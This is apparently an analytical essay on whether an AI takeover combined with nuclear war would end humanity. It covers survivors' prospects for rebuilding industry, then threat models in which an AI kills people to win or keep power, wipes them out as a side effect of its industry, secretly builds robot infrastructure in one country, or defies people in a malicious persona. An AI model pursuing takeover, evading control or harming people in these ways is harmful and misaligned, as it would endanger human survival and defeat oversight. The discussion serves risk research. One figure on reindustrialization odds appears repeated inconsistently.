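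Grilo's multiplication also becomes unreliable in this case. His simulation draws the number of explosions and the share aimed at cities independently, but an AI that wanted a destructive war might increase both together. His estimate of one in a million and the higher figures suggested here also assume that nobody is trying to kill the survivors. In a takeover that includes a nuclear war, the chance of extinction depends mostly on what the AI does afterwards.

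## Whether survivors could rebuild

If no AI is in control after the war, the collapse is permanent only if the survivors and their descendants never rebuild industry. No university has a department that studies this, according to 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*. Rodriguez may have spent more time on it than anyone else, and has written a series of articles on recovery.

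### The first years

In 2020 Rodriguez looked at whether a collapse would lead to extinction within about a generation. She defined collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's industrial farming, water, power, transport, communications and government at once, for more than six months. She considered three disasters.

| Killed at the outset | Survivors | Other damage | Her judgement of extinction |
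|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure and a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | The same, with biological weapons as well | Fairly unlikely |

Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

Survivors would start with what remained in shops, warehouses, fuel tanks and libraries. Rodriguez calls the time these supplies would last the "grace period". Four billion survivors would use them up in several months to a year, and she expects people to fight over them until only 10 to 100 million were alive. That many could live on the rest for perhaps a decade, long enough to learn to farm and fish. For the nuclear case, she assumes the war destroys 55 percent of the supplies, because about that share of humanity lives in nuclear-armed countries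 or allies of them. If only 800,000 people survived, the food would go bad long before they could eat it all.

The projected fall from four billion people to 100 million or fewer looks much too pessimistic for a disaster that leaves fields and machines undamaged. One reader pointed out that the surviving half of the population could work the best half of the farmland and would have twice as much stored food per person. A nuclear winter would also ruin harvests. Rodriguez expects between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions of people to survive one, and the famine studies suggest a number at the top of that range or higher.

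Many survivors would not know how to live off the land. More than a hundred men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where the Inuit lived well, because they could not hunt as the Inuit did. Rodriguez found that a best-selling survival handbook contains almost all the facts that could have saved such explorers, but reading about how to hunt seals does not give someone the skill to do it. Her stronger argument is that one to two billion people already live by subsistence farming.

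She also argues from the number of separate groups. If there are n groups, and each has a chance p of dying out regardless of what happens to the others, the chance that all of them die out is pⁿ. With 800,000 survivors:

800 groups of 1,000, each with a 99% chance of dying out: 0.99^800 ≈ 1 in 3,000

80 groups of 10,000, each with a 99% chance: 0.99^80 ≈ 45%

80 groups of 10,000, each with a 90% chance: 0.9^80 ≈ 1 in 4,600

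Even bands too small to last alone might find one another. If the 800,000 survivors lived in bands of ten, each band would have to search only an area about the size of Oxfordshire to meet another.

These calculations show that local bad luck, such as a drought or an outbreak of disease, is very unlikely to kill all the survivors. They are of little use for estimating the risk from a cause that all the groups share. If something has a 1 percent chance of killing every group, the risk of extinction is at least 1 percent, however many groups there are. Rodriguez acknowledges that a nuclear winter would affect everybody, and that her figures are too low if the groups' fates are linked.

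### The argument that people would recover

MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that humanity would probably recover even if 99 percent of people died. A Happier World, a video series that summarised his chapter on collapse, gives the main reasons. There would be 80 million survivors, about as many people as were alive in 2500 BC, but they would have machines to copy, tools, buildings and written knowledge, and probably some engineers and chemists. They would also have wheat, maize and potatoes that farmers had spent thousands of years improving. A war fought mostly in the Northern Hemisphere would leave many southern towns and workshops standing.

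Haydn Belfield, who studies global catastrophic risks, reaches a similar conclusion in a chapter of *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), a collection on the lessons of past collapses. By his own summary, he thinks unrecoverable collapse is unlikely but cannot be ruled out, and he worries more about which political and ethical systems would dominate afterwards.

Regaining the population would take a long time. To get from 80 million back to eight billion, it has to grow 100-fold, and at a steady yearly growth rate g this takes

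ln(100) ÷ ln(1 + g) years

| Growth per year | Years to regain 8 billion | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 463 | Slightly faster than the world grows now |
| 0.2% | 2,300 | Europe after the Black Death, if a third of people died |
| 0.1% | 4,600 | The average since 2500 BC |

Industry doesn't need eight billion people, however. The world had about a billion in 1800, when Britain was industrialising. Eighty million survivors would grow to a billion in about 250 years at 1 percent annual growth, or 1,260 years at 0.2 percent. Growth would depend largely on how many children survived, and people who knew that germs cause disease could save many of them with soap, latrines and boiled water.

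*How long until recovery after collapse?* (Jehn, 2024) estimates how long recovery would take from a much worse starting point, with everyone living as foragers. It allows around 2,000 years to establish farming, 2,500 to build a complex pre-industrial society and 500 to industrialise. The total is about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500, assuming a good climate and success at every stage.

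Survivors who still had seeds and ploughs would not have to repeat the first 2,000 years. A region that kept its towns and government would have to repeat only the last 500. China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80 percent to 25 percent in 50 years, but it could borrow from countries that were already industrial. Survivors would have only books and wreckage to learn from, so they would probably take longer than China but less time than Britain.

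### Coal, oil and their substitutes

The most serious objection is that survivors may lack the fuel to industrialise again. Britain industrialised with coal that miners could reach using picks and simple pumps, and people have since burned much of the coal and oil that is easy to reach. A reader of Jehn's essay argued that fossil fuels made industry possible, so a society without them would be unlikely ever to get it back.

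MacAskill shares this worry. A Happier World's summary warns that 80 million people would find it extremely hard to industrialise if coal became hard to reach, and treats this as another reason to stop burning coal. MacAskill (2022) also recommended an essay by Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a handbook for rebuilding civilization from scratch, but MacAskill regretted the essay's conclusion that rebuilding without fossil fuels would be difficult.

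But plenty of coal is left. Known reserves would last more than a century at today's rate of use, or over 10,000 years for 80 million people who each used as much as people do now. Much of this coal is deep underground, but large open-cast mines in places such as Wyoming and Australia have already exposed some of it. Oil is a bigger problem, because many of today's wells are kilometres deep or under the sea. Survivors of a war in the near future are therefore unlikely to lack coal completely, though the objection would be stronger if people burned most of the accessible coal before the war.

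Charcoal can replace coal in making iron, and Brazil still uses it for this. Suppose that 80 million people each wanted 230 kilograms of steel a year, roughly today's average, that each tonne took ten tonnes of wood, and that a hectare of managed woodland grew five tonnes a year. They would need

80 million × 0.23 × 10 ÷ 5 ≈ 37 million hectares

This area is slightly larger than Germany and less than 1 percent of the world's forests. By the same calculation, eight billion people would need about nine tenths of all the forest on Earth. Charcoal could therefore support steelmaking for a small industrial society, but one of today's size would eventually need coal or plentiful electricity.

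Survivors could also avoid much of the smelting. Jehn notes that many metals may be easier to get than they were before, because people have already refined them and survivors would only have to melt them again. Steel rusts, but the rails, cars and girders built for eight billion people would supply 80 million survivors for a long time.

Rivers could provide power. Many early British cotton mills ran on water wheels, and Norway now gets most of its electricity from dams. Survivors could repair some existing dams and generators, and build simple new generators from copper wire and magnets. A shortage of fossil fuels would probably make recovery slower and more uneven. It would make recovery impossible only if charcoal, water power and the remaining coal all fell short everywhere.

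### Farming without factories

A society can build industry only if its farmers grow more food than they eat. According to Jehn, 50 to 80 percent of people in pre-industrial societies worked in farming. Without fertiliser, pesticides and diesel, the share of survivors who farm would rise back towards that range.

Even so, Monteiro and colleagues expect that farming with oxen would meet 30 percent of the world's food needs in a nuclear winter without trade. That would feed some 2.4 billion people, and harvests should improve as the sunlight returned. If only 80 million people were alive, they could choose the best land, but they would need suitable seed. A reader of Rodriguez's essay, from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, passed on a warning that modern crop varieties might do worse than traditional ones without fertiliser and pesticides. The same reader thought people would have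 to make hand tools, carts and hand-powered wells very quickly.

### Lost skills

An example to copy is not always enough for people to reproduce a technology. Builders in western Europe largely stopped making Roman-style concrete after the empire fell, even though the Pantheon's concrete dome was still standing in Rome. Small, isolated groups may lose skills especially easily, because a craft can disappear when the few people who practise it die. Aboriginal Tasmanians, for example, stopped making bone tools during their long isolation.

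Survivors would have books, in far more copies and places than any earlier civilization had. These could teach crop rotation, basic chemistry and how a generator works. They would be much less useful for skills that people learn by practice, such as running a factory that makes advanced computer chips. So survivors might regain the technology of 1900 long before that of 2000, but a society at the level of 1900 would have schools and laboratories where people could work out the rest.

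### A changed climate and further wars

Farming began only after the last ice age, when the climate became warmer and more stable. Jehn doubts that the climate of the coming centuries will be as favourable. A nuclear winter would fade within about 15 years, but the carbon dioxide already in the air would keep warming the planet for much longer.

MacAskill predicted that warming of seven to ten degrees would do enormous harm to poor tropical countries, but he found it hard to see how even this could lead directly to collapse (quoted in Schliesser, 2022, *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1*). He was considering a working civilization, and scattered survivors would cope less well. However, a war that destroyed most industry would also end most emissions, so survivors of a war fought soon would face roughly today's warming. The worst case is a war fought after most coal has been burned,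 since survivors would then have a hotter climate and less fuel.

Survivors might also fight again. Rodriguez expects violence to decline once there is enough food for everyone, because fighting would then be more dangerous than sharing. Her readers objected that people also fight for revenge or because they fear the other side will strike first, and that billions of deaths would leave many grievances. One added that groups might regain control of powerful weapons before they had working laws or treaties.

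These are good objections, and Rodriguez says she spent only an hour or two on this part of the nuclear case. But groups without fuel or aircraft would struggle to attack people on other continents, and warheads become unreliable without maintenance. Repeated wars could delay recovery for centuries in one region while another rebuilt.

### Industry has begun only once

People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, but industrialisation began only in Britain and spread from there. Historians still disagree about why. If industrialisation required a rare combination of coal, high wages, useful science and tolerant government, survivors might wait a very long time for those conditions to recur.

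Industrialisation began independently only once, in Britain, but this is weak evidence that it is rare, because other countries could then copy Britain and had no chance to industrialise independently. China under the Song dynasty, which began in 960, already had printing, blast furnaces and water-powered textile machinery. Survivors would also know that engines and electric power are possible, which no one in Song China knew.

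Farming began roughly 10,000 years ago, and there has been one industrial revolution since, which suggests a chance of about 1 percent per century. At that rate, the chance that survivors would go 100,000 years without reindustrializing is about 1 in 22,000. If the true rate is ten times lower, that chance rises to 37 percent, but the chance of going a million years without reindustrializing is about 1 in 22,000.

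### What past collapses can show

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter defines collapse as a rapid and significant loss of social and political complexity (Sabin Roman, *Theories and Models*, 2023). Many societies have collapsed by this definition, but humanity as a whole has always survived. Jehn describes a 2024 study in which Philip Riris and colleagues used radiocarbon dates to trace regional populations over 30,000 years. Most populations recovered from a decline within 100 to 500 years, and the longest downturn lasted 2,000 years.

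These cases are much weaker evidence about a worldwide collapse than their number suggests, because other societies survived nearby. The city of Rome took about 1,400 years to regain its peak population, but Constantinople, the eastern capital, kept much of its learning. When the Bronze Age kingdoms around the eastern Mediterranean fell around 1200 BC, Egypt and Assyria survived, though weakened. The Greeks lost writing for centuries, then adapted an alphabet from the Phoenicians, whose cities had survived.

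The usual examples of recovery have the same limitation, which is that most of the world's people survived. Within days of the atomic bombing, Hiroshima had working water pumps and a limited rail service, and its population recovered within a decade, but the rest of Japan could send food, materials and new residents. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans, and their numbers took two centuries to recover, but it left the fields, animals and buildings intact and killed only about a tenth of the world's people. No known disaster has killed more than a fifth of the world's people.

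Riris's group also found that populations with more frequent setbacks tended to recover faster, and Jehn thinks modern civilization might recover slowly because it has had so little practice. But the comparison is uncertain, and modern civilization might instead recover faster, because none of those earlier populations had printed instructions for rebuilding what they had lost.

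## Whether an AI would have to kill the survivors itself

If hundreds of millions of people survived a nuclear war and the famine after it, humanity would die out only if something else killed them or their descendants. In an AI takeover, the obvious candidate is the AI, which would need both a reason to do it and machines that still worked.

### Why an AI might kill people

In Redwood Research's notes on AI takeover, Greenblatt distinguishes three causes of death. An AI might kill people to win power or to keep it. It might ruin their environment as its industry grew, without any hostility toward them. Or it might want people dead, perhaps because training gave it an odd preference about humans.

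He guesses that a takeover would kill about half of humanity on average, with about a 25 percent chance of extinction.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Chance that a large share of people die | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | 25% | 30% |
| Winning or keeping power | 5% | No figure | 25% |
| A wish to kill people | 4% | 8% | No figure |
| All causes | About 25% | No figure | About 50% |

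The figures for winning or keeping power assume that industrial growth doesn't cause extinction. Allowing for that, the chances of extinction add up to about 23 percent, which Greenblatt rounds to 25. In the other 75 percent of cases he expects about 35 percent of people to die, so the average share killed is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 51%

Greenblatt calls the notes "low-effort", and all these numbers are guesses. Nuclear war would belong in the row for winning or keeping power, which accounts for only about a fifth of his total chance of extinction. Most of the danger in his breakdown comes later, from industrial growth, and people who had survived a war would face it too.

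He also thinks a weaker AI would probably kill a larger share of people, because it would be less sure of winning without doing so. But it might need human allies for a while, which would give it a reason to spare them.

### Why sparing people would cost very little

Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction no higher than 25 percent because he thinks an AI with effectively all power would give up very little by keeping people alive. Doing so would probably delay its expansion into space by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that the AI would give up well under a billionth of the resources it would eventually control, so even one that cared about people only very slightly might keep them alive.

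He gives an 85 percent chance that an AI would have at least some small motive to keep people alive. It might care a little about them, or expect other civilizations to reward it for sparing them. But he initially puts the chance that a small motive would not be enough at about 20 percent. The AI might be too impatient to accept any delay, or it might be racing against other AI systems. It might also just never get round to it, as people often neglect their least important goals. Together these figures give

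0.85 × 0.8 ≈ 70%

for the chance that a small motive exists and is enough. He adds a 30 percent chance of a much stronger motive, which would make survival somewhat likelier.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a similar argument in the comments on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. A trillionth of humanity's annual budget is about $100, and people spend far more than that each year on things they hardly care about.

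This argument applies to an AI that already has abundant resources, which an AI would not have just after a nuclear war. Feeding a billion starving people might take much of the surviving industry, far more than a billionth of the AI's resources. Greenblatt accepts that a tiny motive would do little to reduce deaths during the takeover itself. An AI that would have looked after people if resources were abundant might therefore let most of them starve after a nuclear war. That would greatly raise the death toll without causing extinction, since the famine studies already assume that nobody comes to help and still project survivors.

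### Why survivors could not hide from an AI's industry

AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* accepts that a nuclear war would probably leave many people alive. It reports that participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament often argued that an AI takeover would too, because people in remote places would pose no threat and an AI could ignore them. It replies that distance would not protect people from a growing technological civilization. An AI that cared about nothing human could cover the Earth with factories and data centres, heat it with their waste heat, or take its sunlight. New Zealand's isolation might protect it from famine after a nuclear war, but would not protect it from these changes.

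A rough calculation shows how little a war might delay the danger. The world uses about 20 terawatts of energy, nearly all of which ends up as heat, while the Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight. If an AI's industry started at today's size and kept growing on Earth, its waste heat would match the sun's after

log₂(122,000 ÷ 20) ≈ 12.6 doublings

The planet would become uninhabitable well before then. If a war first destroyed 99 percent of the world's industry, the AI would need only log₂(100), or about 6.6, more doublings. With industry doubling every year, the war would give the survivors less than seven more years. This assumes that the AI can rebuild at all.

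Soares gives two reasons why a completely indifferent superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would kill everyone. First, it could use the energy in plants, animals and the sun for its own projects. Second, people who had built one superintelligence might build another, and killing them would be easier than guarding against that forever. A commenter replied that guarding people would take little energy, since even several AI guards per person would not need much compared with the person's own body. The risk of a second superintelligence would be even lower after a nuclear war, because scattered farmers couldn't build one, although their descendants might.

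Soares says the essay covers only an AI that doesn't care about people at all. In the comments he allows that an AI might well care slightly about something resembling humans, but he expects it would then replace people with a version it liked better, which he would count as killing them. So his disagreement with Greenblatt and Christiano is mainly about what an AI would want. Research on nuclear winter can't settle that, and there has never been a superintelligence to observe. The side-effect argument is a convincing account of what would happen to survivors if the AI were indifferent to them, but it doesn't establish that the AI would be indifferent.

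Christiano thinks humanity would most likely die after a takeover because of conflict between AI systems. As a group, the systems would gain almost nothing by growing a few days faster, but those days could decide which one ended up with most of the resources. Any system that slowed down for people's sake would risk losing those resources to a rival.

### Few deaths or nearly everyone

John Clark Levin, who has written a reply to Greenblatt, thinks superintelligent AI is unlikely to kill around half of humanity. He expects it to kill either very few people or nearly everyone.

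Levin argues that people would fight an AI that was boiling the oceans, and that either they would win early or the AI would exterminate them to end the threat. He also argues that societies under attack hold out fairly well until their defences fail, and then collapse. For example, hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army may protect civilians from genocide until it loses. He also draws a comparison with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles would leave half the passengers alive.

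His estimates are a 63 percent chance that superintelligence kills less than 1 percent of people, an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent, and a 29 percent chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo. He says this implies that a takeover would kill about 89 percent of people on average. That figure comes out if none of the takeovers are in the 63 percent and the middle cases kill half of humanity:

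(0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) ÷ 0.37 ≈ 89%

On this reading, the cases with few deaths are the ones where no AI takes over. If one does, Levin's numbers imply a 78 percent chance of extinction or near-extinction and a 22 percent chance of something between that and few deaths. He therefore disagrees with Greenblatt more than "few deaths or extinction" suggests, since Greenblatt thinks an AI could take over and leave most people alive.

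Nuclear war is a difficult case for Levin's argument, because it could easily kill between a tenth and four fifths of humanity without anyone aiming for that number. The toll would depend on soot, harvests and trade. Levin could reply that the survivors would have lost their armies, hospitals and power grids, so a hostile AI could then kill them. That is plausible if the AI is in good condition. But the AI would also have less reason to exterminate people who can't fight back, and Levin's case for extermination depends heavily on their resistance.

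Levin's best point against Greenblatt is that an AI might not weigh the consequences of its actions sensibly. He observes that when current AI systems defy people, they have usually slipped into a deluded or malicious persona. An AI in that state might kill people even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests. Greenblatt allows for irrational behaviour but thinks it fairly unlikely to matter, and neither has much evidence about how a far more capable system would behave.

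### Who would keep the AI running

RAND's researchers thought an AI could not wipe out humanity unless it could keep running without people. Alexey Turchin, who studies risks to human survival, argues that to do so it would need robots that could run the power supply and make more machines. Without them, an AI could still rule the world by getting people to do the work, or it could destroy both humanity and itself.

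He leaves out superintelligence and microscopic self-copying robots to see whether AI would be dangerous without them. The AI in his scenario secretly takes over one country and has robots build more robots there. He guesses that this might take about a year, with chip factories as the hardest part. The infrastructure would eventually have to be about as large as the world economy, and other countries could discover and bomb it while it was growing.

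Turchin uses the same argument against the *Terminator* films. He thinks Skynet, the films' AI, started a nuclear war too early, when it had only a few drones and the war would destroy most chip factories.

One of his readers suggested that an AI might be able to start again with a single robot, solar panels and a room full of equipment if the robot salvaged parts from abandoned cities. Another replied that the robot would wear out long before it could make new chips. A third pointed out that solar panels last 25 to 30 years, and that an AI could use simpler chipmaking methods that people avoid because they are slow and expensive. Chips look like the main obstacle, though an AI might have years to overcome it if enough existing chips survived the war.

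### What robots could do in late 2026

Robots were improving very quickly in late 2026, but they were a long way from replacing the people who keep computers running.

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a February review for the research group Epoch AI, found that robots were picking items in warehouses commercially, while most other handling and assembly was still confined to laboratories. No one had tried using a robot to connect all the cables inside a desktop computer, a basic task in computer repair. Robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. The main obstacle was that they seldom coped with objects and places they had not trained on.

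In an earlier test, Anthropic found that general-purpose language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but did better when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move.

By November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) had announced a new Google DeepMind model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes a trial in which humanoid robots used the model to sort loose metal brackets into containers on car production lines in Hungary and Germany. The 96 percent success rate is for this one task, and the project is still a proof of concept.

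Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested a wider range of skills in simulation. Each language model practised a task five times, kept its notes and code, and then tried the task in ten new scenes. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Astra fitted a part onto a moving cart every time, but no model got a piece of laundry into the washing machine and left it there.

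Real robots are harder to control than simulated ones. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2 percent of the time in a test of 16 tasks on two-armed robots, up from 19.6 percent for its predecessor two months earlier. It was also the first model to tie a knot or spread out a T-shirt. Playground, a company that evaluates robots, reports in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) that the best language model fully completed one in ten of the hardest tasks on another real-robot test. Each success took about 30 minutes and cost $115.

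Even 96 percent is far too low for long jobs. Suppose a repair has 50 steps and the robot can't recover from a mistake:

96% success at each step: 0.96^50 ≈ 13%

99.9% success at each step: 0.999^50 ≈ 95%

Robots can often retry after a mistake, such as dropping a bracket, so their real success rates would be higher than these figures. But retrying doesn't help a robot that has broken the last spare part for a generator. A robot in a ruined city would also face rubble, damaged machines and missing tools, which these tests don't include.

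This evidence supports Turchin's argument for now. If a nuclear war in late 2026 killed or scattered the people who ran an AI's power stations and data centres, robots could not take over from them. That may soon change. Playground calculates that if progress continues at the pace since September, the best system will complete about nine in ten of those hardest tasks within a year. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would complete about a quarter. Even perfect robots would be too few at first, because someone would have to build millions of them, along with the mines, power stations and chip plants they would run.

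An AI could also survive by keeping human workers. A war between the United States and Russia would leave data centres standing in many neutral countries, where engineers might go on running them without knowing or caring what the AI wanted. Hungry people might work for it for food. The AI would then have a strong reason to keep some people alive, but only until it could replace them. Soares compares people to horses, whose numbers fell steeply after the invention of the car and which survive today largely because people like them.

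### When a war would change the danger

For an AI to cause extinction, it has to end up in control and then kill everyone, on purpose or as a side effect:

chance of extinction by AI = chance that it gains lasting control × chance that it then causes extinction

A nuclear war could change either number. The table uses Greenblatt's 25 percent for the second number and invented values for the first. It omits the small chance that the war alone causes extinction.

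| Situation when the war begins | Chance of AI control without war | Chance of AI control after war | Extinction by AI without war | Extinction by AI after war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI depends on people and factories in the countries at war | 40% | 10% | 10% | 2.5% |
| The AI has its own robots, power and chips in a safe place | 40% | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| Nobody could stop the AI anyway | 100% | 100% | 25% | 25% |

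In the top row, the war does more damage to the AI than to its opponents. Their advantage might be temporary, because copies of the AI could remain on undamaged drives until somebody restored the power, and survivors desperate for help might switch one on. In the middle row, the war removes the governments and armies that might have stopped the AI, and the AI can rebuild faster than people can. In the bottom row, the survivors' fate depends entirely on what the AI wants.

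The second number probably wouldn't stay at 25 percent after a war. It would rise if two or more AI systems survived in different countries and raced to rebuild, because Christiano's worry about conflict would then apply. It would also rise if the surviving AI was strong enough to win but too weak to be safe while people were alive. It would fall if the AI needed human workers for decades, giving people time to organise against or bargain with it.

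Given the robots of late 2026, the top row best fits a war that destroyed most of the world's data centres and chip plants. A more limited war might leave the AI with enough staff and equipment to keep operating. After a few years of rapid progress in robotics, the middle row could fit even the larger war.
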